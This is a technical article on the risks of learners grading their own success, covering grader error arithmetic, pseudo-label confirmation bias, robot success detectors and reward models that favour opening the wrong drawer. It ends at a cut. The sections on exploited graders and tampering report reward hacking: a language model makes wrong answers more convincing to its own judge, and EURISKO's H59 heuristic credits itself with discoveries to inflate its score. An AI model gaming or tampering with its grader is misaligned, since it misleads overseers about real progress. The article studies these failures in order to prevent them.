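# Risks of agents grading their own success during self-improvement

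## How a learner grades itself, and how the grades go wrong

Many machine-learning systems improve by practice. They attempt a task, receive a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded, and train to produce more attempts like the successful ones. The verdict can come from a person, an outside answer key, or the system itself. For example, a robot's camera software may report that the cup is on the shelf, or a language model may reread its own solution to a maths problem and mark it correct. A verdict from inside the system is called a self-assigned label. The component that issues it is the grader, and the system that trains on it is the learner, which may be a robot policy, a language model, or an agent together with its code and memory.

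One round of self-graded improvement has four steps. The learner makes a batch of attempts, and the grader labels each one a success or a failure. A selection rule then keeps the attempts labeled successes and drops the rest or, in reinforcement learning, scales each attempt's influence according to its label. Finally, an update changes the learner, and the changed learner begins the next round. Most systems update the learner by training the model's weights further, though some agents store accepted attempts in memory or adopt accepted edits to their own code. The harness, the code around the model, runs the cycle and keeps the records.

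Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran this loop on a model that writes small video games. The openly available language model Qwen3-14B wrote eight complete game projects from each of 111 short descriptions. A game engine tried to launch all 888, the harness kept the ones that launched without errors, and the researchers retrained the model on those together with 111 reference projects. After three rounds, the share of projects that launched without errors had risen from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game absent from the training. Because a game that launches may not match its description, a separate judge with no part in the training counted the projects that did both. Their share rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

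Automatic grading saves human labour. Without it, a person would have had to open 888 projects in the first round alone, and somebody would have to watch every grasp of a robot that practises overnight. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error in language-model training, lists the usual reasons for automatic grading: it is cheap, it needs no human annotation, and it has a reputation for being hard to game. The survey's evidence undermines that reputation.

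### Kinds of grader

Graders differ in the evidence they use.

- A sensor check reads a physical quantity. If a gripper's fingers stop before they touch each other, they are holding something.
- A success detector decides from sensors or camera images whether a robot completed its task, for instance whether a drawer is shut.
- A language model can judge text, as when it rereads its own summary of an email and answers whether the summary is accurate.
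- A vote compares the learner's own samples. The learner works the same sum twenty times, and the most common result becomes the pseudo-label, an answer the learner produced itself and then treats as correct.
- An automated test executes the attempt. To grade a program that sorts names, the harness runs it on a few lists and inspects the output.

Programs that check answers against an outside key are not strictly self-grading, but they also make mistakes. For example, a checker that compares only the text will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

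### The pass rate and the share of wrong labels

A few quantities describe what any of these graders does to a round of training. The true success rate, a, is the share of attempts that really succeed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. The pass rate, p, is the share of all attempts that the grader accepts. Accepted attempts are either real successes that got through or failures that slipped past, so

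p = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

and the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

(1 − a)FPR / p.

When a learner trains on the attempts its grader accepts, the share of failures in the training data depends on how often the learner succeeds. If a grader accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, and the learner succeeds 20% of the time, then out of 100 attempts the grader accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures, so 46% of the training data is failures. Once the learner succeeds 80% of the time, the same grader accepts 76 successes and 4 failures, and the share of failures falls to 5%.

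| True success rate | Pass rate | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 80% |
| 20% | 35% | 46% |
| 50% | 58% | 17% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |

The grader is the same in every row. A weak learner produces so many failures that even a modest false positive rate makes them a large share of what the grader accepts. To keep failures to 5% of accepted attempts at a success rate of 20%, the grader would have to accept no more than 1.25% of failures.

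Many real graders are nowhere near that accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that one language model, grading answers to a standard set of competition maths problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a learner were right a fifth of the time, 62% of the answers such a grader accepted would be wrong. On the same problems, a rule-based checker with an answer key rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. Models that check their own work seem to lean heavily towards acceptance. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A grader with that imbalance that rejected 2% of right answers would accept about 53% of wrong ones.

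Zhou and colleagues measured how incorrect training examples affect learning on introductory programming problems. They retrained a small model on 1,300 accepted programs and varied only the fraction that were correct. The gain on unseen problems was 7.39 percentage points when every program was correct, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were, so it was nearly proportional to the fraction correct. False negatives had almost no effect in this design. When the researchers hid three quarters of the correct programs but still filled the quota, the result changed by 0.03 points. If the same relationship held elsewhere, the grader in the table would deliver a little over half of the possible gain at 20% success and nearly all of it at 80%. However, the researchers inserted the wrong programs themselves, so the learner had no chance to seek out the grader's weak spots. False negatives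 also do little harm here because the method only filters programs, whereas in reinforcement learning a false rejection pushes the learner away from a correct attempt.

The harness records p, while a and the two error rates stay hidden unless somebody has an independent check, a measure of true success that the loop does not train on or select by and that does not share the grader's errors. Subtracting a from p gives the amount by which the loop overstates success:

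p − a = (1 − a)FPR − a·FNR.

This can never exceed 1 − a, the learner's own failure rate. It can also be zero even when some labels are wrong. In the last row of the table, eight labels in every hundred are wrong, but the pass rate still equals the success rate because four false acceptances cancel four false rejections.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how far a checker's estimate of the error rate can differ from the true rate. A small model answered school maths problems, and a second model checked each answer without access to the answer key. A teacher model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model trained on the replacements. The checker's estimate of the delivered error rate stayed near 3% in every round. The true rate, computed from the withheld key, ranged from 14% to 32%, and training had made the small model worse.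 This was a single training run, and the results for each round could differ in another, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by that variation. Rejected answers reveal the errors that the checker can detect, but any wrong answers it accepts are recorded as correct.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments that planted different error patterns in the checker for a simple task. Some patterns slowed learning, some stalled it and some destroyed the model's ability, and the overall error rate did not predict which. People often lump together four problems that need separating here: random label error, self-confirmation, an exploited grader, and tampering with the grader. Each can come with label drift, a change over rounds in how often the labels are wrong.

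### Random label error

Errors are random when the grader misjudges all failures with one fixed probability and all successes with another, whatever the attempt contains. A success then earns a reward with probability 1 − FNR and a failure with probability FPR. The difference,

J = 1 − FNR − FPR,

goes by the name of Youden's index. For the grader in the table it is 0.75. As long as J is positive, training favours real successes on average, only with a weaker signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) turned this into a prediction and tested it on Python programming tasks: accuracy should improve when J is above zero, drift when it is zero and fall when it is negative, and for any positive J the noise should change the speed of learning and leave the destination alone.

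Models can learn well even when many rewards are wrong. In one run cited by Gupta and Joshi, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, so the theory is incomplete. Training on a fixed budget, or with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, can also turn a delay in learning into a permanent loss. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

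When a grader makes random errors at fixed rates, the share of its labels that are wrong still changes with the learner's success rate, a. That share is (1 − a)FPR + a·FNR, where FPR and FNR are the grader's false positive and false negative rates. For the grader in the table, it falls from 17% to 8% as the success rate rises from 20% to 80%. If a grader is more likely to reject a success than to accept a failure, the share rises as the learner improves.

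### Self-confirmation

Self-confirmation happens when a learner trains on its own mistaken verdict, which makes it repeat the mistake more often and with more confidence. Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a device that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. The device converges to the best possible detector when a teacher supplies the right answers. If its own output replaces the teacher's answers, it no longer does, but "in any practical case it performs almost as well".

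Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, studied a receiver that decides which of two signals has arrived and estimates how common each signal is from its own past decisions. A few early mistakes in favor of one signal make it appear more common, which makes the receiver readier to report it again. The estimated frequency can then go to 0 or 1, which they called a runaway. A runaway is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio and quite improbable at moderate ratios, but its probability is never zero. The same self-teaching receiver can therefore be nearly optimal or useless, depending on how good its first guesses are.

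That dependence reappears in modern image classification, where the technique is called pseudo-labelling. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using correct labels for a small part of the collection and the network's own predictions as labels for the rest. With 4,000 correct labels, its error was 11.40%, compared with 19.26% for a network trained on the correctly labelled images alone. With 500, its error was 52.44%, compared with 43.64%. The baselines come from a different evaluation set and somewhat different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pseudo-labels helped the network with 4,000 correct labels and harmed the one with 500.

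Arazo and colleagues used the established term "confirmation bias" for this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels, and they measured the network's confidence in its wrong predictions rising during training. Two changes reduced the error with 500 labels to 13.68%. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence. The other was a rule that every batch of 100 images include at least 16 with correct labels, compared with about one by chance. Mixup without the rule left the error at 32.10%, so much of the improvement depended on the steady supply of outside labels.

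In self-confirmation, the learner and the grader are the same network or share one, so every update to the learner also changes the grader. Labels can therefore get worse even when the inputs stay the same. Rewards based on a vote among the learner's own samples can get worse in the same way.

### Exploited graders

A grader is exploited when training teaches the learner to trigger the grader's errors, so that scores rise without a matching rise in success. For this to happen, the error must depend on something in the attempt, such as a phrase, a format or an angle to the camera, and the learner must produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi give a clear example in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. On arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a sound checker reached 85.6% correct. When the checker also accepted wrong answers associated with the word "python",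 the model ended at 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward compared with answering correctly.

This kind of error can arise without anyone planting it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by not allowing written reasoning. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy, measured by an exact-match check hidden from the loop, stayed near 0.20. The wrong answers became more convincing even to a frozen copy of the judge from before training, whose false positive rate on a sample of the answers rose from 0.65 to 0.89. In a control run with exact match as the reward, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by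 three points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. With written reasoning allowed, accuracy was around 0.8 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly a tenth. That fits the ceiling of 1 − a, since a more accurate learner has fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

In this kind of drift, the learner's attempts change while the grader stays the same. A milder form occurs without exploitation, because better learners make subtler mistakes. Rajput and colleagues kept one checker fixed and gave it answers from models of different sizes, with no training in between. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. With an increase that large, the table above would no longer be reassuring. Suppose a learner goes from 20% to 50% success while the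 false positive rate rises from 12% to 55% and the false negative rate stays at 5%. The wrong share of its accepted data would then rise from 34% to 37%, even though the learner had improved.

### Tampering with the grader

Tampering means that the learner changes the grader itself, the data it reads or the scores it writes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), distinguishes tampering from bias in a fixed evaluator and from shifts in an evaluator's standards over time. These problems need different remedies. A more accurate judge may help against convincing wrong answers, but it does not stop a coding agent with permission to edit the scoring code. Drift under tampering can be abrupt, because one successful edit may make every later label worthless.

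The classic case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb), including heuristics for finding other heuristics. Each item in its memory had a Worth between 0 and 1000, which reflected how useful the item had been and influenced what the program did next. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. His team could not see at first what was so good about it. After close monitoring, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

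H59 falsified the records used to calculate Worth without changing the formula itself, which puts it closer to tampering than to exploitation. This required no intention to cheat, because the program favoured heuristics with high scores and H59 had an easy way to get them. Fixing the problem was awkward because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could in principle alter any safeguard written there. Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

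Lenat also graded EURISKO's heuristics himself. While the program was designing fleets for a space-combat game, he went through the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time, deleted heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. EURISKO went on to win a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. For decades, outsiders had to rely almost entirely on his account. According to LessWrong, an online forum with an entry on the program, the source code was found in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory only after Lenat died in 2023.

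## Choosing a success check for a robot

A robot's success check has to distinguish the outcomes that matter for the task, using only what the robot can measure. The designer should list those outcomes, find a sensor whose readings differ between them, and then test the finished check on failures that nobody staged. The list has to come before the choice of sensor because training can't recover a difference that the sensors never recorded.

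Suppose a robot must pick the red block out of a pile and push it through the square hole in a box lid. Its list might look like this.

| Outcomes to tell apart | A measurement that differs |
|---|---|
| The gripper holds something, or it closed on nothing | The gap between the fingers, or the force on them |
| The grasp lasts, or the block slips out on the way up | The same measurement, taken after the lift |
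| The gripper holds the red block, or a blue one | A camera image of the held object |
| The block is in the hole, or rests on the rim | A close view of the hole, or the contact force |

A check that works for the top row may be useless for the bottom one, even on the same robot.

### Grasping robots that labelled their own attempts

Grasping was a natural place to start because a robot can tell from simple measurements whether its gripper is holding something. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot practise for 700 hours on a cluttered table. In each trial, the robot chose a random grasp point and angle, closed its gripper, raised it 20 cm and used the gripper's force sensor to label the attempt a success or failure. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. Random grasps succeeded 8% of the time. The rate rose to 38%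 when a neural network trained on the results chose the grasps, though some of the objects were ones the robot had already practised with.

Reading the sensor after the lift detects when an object has slipped out on the way up, but force alone does not identify the object. Successes were so rare that if the sensor had counted just 1% of failed grasps as successes, about one in nine recorded successes would have been wrong. The network later predicted the outcome of grasps on unfamiliar objects with 79.5% accuracy, but the test labels came from the same sensor, so that figure does not measure the sensor's mistakes.

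In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected over 800,000 grasp attempts on up to 14 robots. They counted a grasp as a success if the gripper's fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. This rule often missed thin objects, so they added a drop test. The robot photographs the bin, opens its gripper above it and takes a second photograph. If the two pictures differ, something fell out of the gripper, so the grasp counts as a success.

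*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used the same comparison of pictures as the reward for reinforcement learning. Seven robots made 580,000 attempts, and the final policy grasped unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. The researchers examined the 28 test attempts that the check had marked as failures and found that 3 were good grasps. They suspected that the comparison could overlook small objects, but concluded that a very good policy can emerge despite a little noise in the reward. However, their audit could not find false positives, because it covered none of the roughly 690 attempts that passed.

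The same tests show why the timing of a check matters. The robot often lifted a soft toy octopus by one tentacle, and the policy ended the attempt, apparently because the grasp looked successful in the camera view. The toy then slipped out as the arm rose further. The check ran after that, so it recorded a failure where a check at the moment the policy stopped would have recorded a success.

None of these checks covers the third row of the table. To empty a bin, a robot only needs to check that its gripper holds something, but to fetch a particular object, it must also check that it picked up the right one. *Grasp2Vec* (2018) addressed this by learning image features that represent which objects are in a scene, again without human labels. Such gaps also have physical consequences because, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out, the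 robot uses real hardware to act on an error that training has reinforced.

### Joint readings or a camera

A check built from the arm's own joint readings requires almost no extra resources to run. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measured how often such a check is wrong when it reports success, and which sensor could reveal the error. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot on two tasks: passing a cube from one arm to the other, and inserting a peg into a socket. Slight shifts in the objects' positions and changes in their friction made a scripted controller sometimes fail, so no failures had to be created by editing labels. The robot's check used only joint data, while the simulator recorded the true outcome.

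Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that the check had flagged as successes and trained two classifiers to find the false ones. One used the joint velocities, and the other used three numbers giving the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. The table shows the results on 150 attempts held out from training.

| Task | Flagged successes that were false | False ones found from joint data | False ones found from the camera |
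|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 47.6% | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 31.8% | 65% | 94% |

On peg insertion, the joint classifier also rejected 19% of the real successes, compared with 1% for the camera. At those rates, about 17% of the flagged insertions kept after filtering with joint data would still be false, versus about 3% with the camera.

Bedi treats the joint figures of 97% and 65% as upper bounds. The simulator added no noise to the readings, and the classifier relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real robot would hide. The failed transfers also changed the weight on the arm, which made them unusually easy to detect from the joints. In the insertion task, the scripted controller steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained clues about the outcome that another controller might not produce.

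Some of the same caution applies to the camera figures, because the simulated images were clean enough for the program to find the object by its colour. Both classifiers also learned from true outcomes from the simulator. On a real robot, a person would have to label a few hundred attempts to train either classifier.

### From written rules to learned detectors

A rule such as "the two pictures differ" fits one task. A robot that folds towels and stacks cups would need a separate rule for each, and a rule for a folded towel is hard to write. Learned detectors are trained on examples instead of following a written rule. VICE, a method from 2018, trained a classifier on examples of the desired outcome and used the classifier's output as the reward.

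Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, made a more general success detector possible. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes how, in 2023, Du and colleagues framed success detection as a question about images and measured how well the answers carried over to new instructions and environments. The same model can then judge many tasks, because it receives the instruction along with a recording and answers whether the robot succeeded.

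Current reward models can also score partial success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score an attempt's progress from 1 to 5. Large collections of robot recordings contain few failures, so the researchers created some from recordings of successes. They either changed the instruction so that the same motion counted as a failure, or cut the video off before the robot had finished.

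The researchers scored each reward model by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the true one. On three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, which is a good reason to test a detector on recordings before training anything with it. On their benchmark of 2,831 human-verified real-robot episodes, none of 22 models did well on every task, and the researchers' own two came first and fourth. However, mean absolute error is a poor guide to a pass-or-fail check, because scoring a 1 as a 2 adds as much to the error as scoring a 4 as a 5, but only the second mistake counts a near miss as a success.

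The alternative is to have a person judge each attempt, which costs more. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) cites one comparison of seven robot policies that took 600 human-judged episodes at seven institutions. According to the paper, researchers usually run only 20 to 30 trials per policy, too few to distinguish policies with confidence. Chen's detector takes about a quarter of a second per attempt and costs roughly 19 cents per thousand attempts, excluding video handling.

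A person who sees only a recording can't always tell whether the robot succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public collections, and 65 were too ambiguous to judge. An observer standing beside the robot can look into the hole. When human time is scarce, it is often best used to label a sample of attempts and test the automatic check against those labels.

### Testing detectors on natural failures

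Deliberately created failures are convenient for testing, but a detector can learn to recognise how they were made. Editing an instruction often leaves an obvious mismatch with what the robot did, whereas a robot in ordinary use may fail by stopping a peg just short of its seat. FailBench therefore collects 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Three quarters of its failures occurred naturally, and each attempt keeps the outcome label from its original source. The researchers also inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any with wrong or ambiguous labels.

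Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the successes that a detector accepts and the failures that it rejects. In terms of the error rates, it is

1 − (FPR + FNR)/2,

so guessing scores 0.5 however many failures the test contains. Ordinary accuracy can be badly misleading. The developers of RoboFAC-7B, a purpose-built failure detector, had reported 80.6% accuracy on a set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, Navasardyan and colleagues found that it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53.

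The test covered 13 detectors: six general-purpose vision-language models, two models for robot work and five specialised failure detectors. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 0.77, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B with 0.75, but the scores behind the averages varied widely.

| Attempts | How the failures arose | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tabletop tasks | Staged | 0.90 | 0.95 |
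| Moving items between bins | Policy's own errors | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | Policy's own errors | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen tasks | Staged | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Assembly on a task board | Human operator's own errors | 0.60 | 0.58 |

No detector exceeded 0.60 on the assembly task in the main comparison, although further runs of Gemma, some with altered images, reached 0.61 to 0.65. A balanced accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.2, a very weak training signal. Navasardyan and colleagues argue that detectors do well when it is enough to see which object moved, and poorly when success depends on contact, such as whether a part is fully seated. The assembly scores fit this, but the broader explanation is based on reading a small share of the errors rather than counting failure types. Four of the sources include force or audio recordings,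 but the detectors never received them, so the benchmark does not measure how much a contact sensor would help.

All five models specially trained to detect failures scored below the general models they came from, though two of the gaps were negligible. Guardian beat its parent model on the two collections made by its own developers, but on the other eleven taken together it scored 0.596, compared with 0.639 for its parent. RoboReward's larger model, one of the two that did so well on their own benchmark, averaged 0.619 here, compared with 0.675 for its parent. Part of that gap may arise because the model was trained to give scores from 1 to 5 but was asked here for a yes or no. Even so, a detector's score on its developers' own data is a poor guide to how it will do on another robot.

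The researchers also noticed that Gemma tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. Its reasoning about a failed stacking attempt ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." It accepted another attempt in which some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera angle, although two other angles showed them on the table. Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging about 1,870 characters against about 1,460. These observations come from an informal reading of one model's outputs, and two of the specialised detectors were strongly biased towards answering "failure". Gemini also accepted many failed attempts. Of 30 staged household failures, it accepted 18 in the main run and 13 in a rerun.

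Cropping the video to the region that would settle the outcome was a cheap change that helped a little. A model saw four frames and the instruction and drew a box around that region, and the detector then judged the attempt from the cropped video. With Gemini in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, came in simulated scenes where the decisive object was small, while some sources lost about 4 points. Assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591, since even a closer view may not show whether two parts touch. A majority vote among the three best detectors also gained about two points overall, at three times the cost, but reached only 0.55 on assembly.

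Newer models do better than earlier ones on familiar robots and about as well on unfamiliar ones. In October 2026, Chen tested RoboJev, an open detector, on 268 attempts by a robot type in its training data and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.952. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside that data, RoboJev scored 0.782. GPT-6 Astra, which received fewer frames, scored 0.933 and 0.778 on the same two sets. The best entry on the unfamiliar robots, the model RoboJev was built from without the robot training, reached only 0.794. Chen's attempts differ from FailBench's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but both results suggest that a detector needs a new test on each new robot.

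### Setting the cut-off

A detector that gives a probability of success needs a cut-off above which the harness accepts the attempt. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to choose one in *VLAW* for a robot that learned partly from generated video. They produced hundreds of imagined attempts with a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot made certain movements. A vision-language model then picked out the successes for training.

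The researchers had already trained this judge on labelled attempts by the real robot, but its plain yes-or-no answers still counted too many failures as successes. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared both rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand, 22 successes and 18 failures. The last two rows below are calculated from their counts.

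| | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Share of accepted attempts that are wrong | 35% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The stricter cut-off removed six of the eight false positives but rejected five more successes. Correct verdicts rose only from 25 to 26, so the change mostly replaced false positives with false negatives. That made sense for Guo and colleagues, because the world model could easily generate more attempts and their method trained only on accepted ones. It would make less sense on a physical robot that needs a person to reset the scene after every attempt, because rejecting 12 of 22 successes would waste a lot of work.

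The sample is so small that these error rates are rough: two acceptances among 18 failures are compatible with a true false positive rate from about 1% to 35%. On harder tasks, a larger share of the accepted attempts would be failures. Before this training, the robot in *VLAW* succeeded at drawing a circle only 22% of the time. If the judge made errors at the same rates on attempts like those, 70% of the attempts it accepted with a plain "yes" would be failures. With the stricter cut-off, 46% still would be.

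A cut-off of 0.8 does not mean the same thing on every robot. When Chen compared RoboJev's stated probabilities with how often the attempts succeeded, the average gap was about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar robots, the detector often gave probabilities that were too low, so a strict cut-off would discard more successes than its user intended. Anyone who moves a detector to a new robot should label a sample of that robot's attempts, including some that the detector accepts, and use those labels to choose the cut-off.

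## Testing what a robot learns from an imperfect success detector

A success detector can separate successes from failures well in a test and still teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Training makes high-scoring outcomes more common, and a failure that looks like progress may score almost as highly as a success. Before training, a designer therefore needs to know how the detector scores each kind of failure this robot produces. Those failures can change later, because the robot fails in different ways as it improves.

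### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The researchers counted a failed attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most other failures, the robot made little progress. The researchers judged every outcome from the simulator's record of the drawer positions.

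The main reward model, Robometer, received eight video frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and returned a probability of success. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned from demonstrations, and it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each reinforcement learning run used 5,040 attempts. As a control, the researchers trained copies of the policy with a reward calculated from the true position of the middle drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

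| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True position of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. The control's increase of 1.6 points is compatible with no change. Since only the reward differed, the reward models must have caused the extra wrong-object failures. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that training was going well.

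Robometer's developers recommend ending an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Training with the developers' full recipe raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 11.1 points.

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with no further training and 120 trials per row.

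| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the effect carried over to hardware. The improvement in success under Robometer is less certain, because the difference between 21 successes and 13 could be chance.

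### Why the detector looked accurate

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of how well a detector's scores separate successes from failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

On the 512 attempts by the policy before reinforcement learning, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When the comparison covered only successes and wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how often each occurs. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not, and Robometer separated the second group from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

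(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success. The balanced accuracy that FailBench reports can also hide errors on one type of failure, because it pools all failures.

Robometer's problem was that it recognised when a drawer was opening but took little account of which drawer the instruction named. The researchers rescored stored attempts after changing only the wording of the instruction. With "pick up the cup", almost every score fell to near zero, so the model did respond to the type of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and failed attempts that had opened the top one averaged 0.60.

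### Which outcomes become more common

Better ranking alone would not have solved the problem. Reinforcement learning on an existing policy often includes a penalty for moving too far from it, so that training maximises

average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's mix of attempts has moved from the starting policy's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β means stronger training.

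The best policy under this objective has an exact form. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting policy produces attempt x, π(x) the probability under the new policy, and r(x) the attempt's score. The objective is then the sum over all attempts of

π(x) [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x))].

Now define a candidate policy π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(x) and substituting the result turns the objective into

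β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is fixed. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best choice is π = π\*. Training therefore multiplies the frequency of each attempt by exp(score/β) and then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. An outcome becomes more common if its multiplier is above average. Under light training, this happens when its mean score exceeds that of the attempts it competes with, even if it doesn't score higher than successes.

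In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 17% of attempts, acts on the wrong object in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. The detector scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, and β is 0.5, so the multipliers are exp(1.6) = 4.95, exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(0.4) = 1.49. Multiplying each share by its multiplier and rescaling to 100% gives about 34% successes, 25% wrong-object failures and 41% other failures. Wrong-object failures nearly double even though the detector scores every success above every failure and so has a perfect AUROC of 1.

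The next table extends the example to stronger training and to a detector that slightly prefers the wrong object. Each cell gives the share of successes, then the share of wrong-object failures.

| Training | Success 0.8, wrong object 0.75 | Success 0.75, wrong object 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17%, 14% | 17%, 14% |
| β = 0.5 | 34%, 25% | 31%, 28% |
| β = 0.1 | 66%, 33% | 42%, 57% |
| β = 0.02 | 94%, 6% | 9%, 91% |

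After light training, the two detectors look similar. Strong training removes most wrong-object failures with the first detector and most successes with the second. Real scores also vary within each outcome, so the result of very strong training depends on which outcome contains the highest-scoring attempts.

The second pattern appeared when Luo and colleagues restricted training to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences that steered an otherwise frozen policy. In one such drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A drop like that is easy to notice, but the main experiment was more misleading because success kept rising.

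Full training follows the formula only roughly, since it can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. To test the formula, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen by as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight Robometer runs, the measured changes were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

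A similar rule applies to detectors that only accept or reject attempts. If the detector accepts one kind of failure at a higher rate than it accepts attempts overall, that kind of failure makes up a larger share of the training data than it did of the attempts.

### A check to run before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test:
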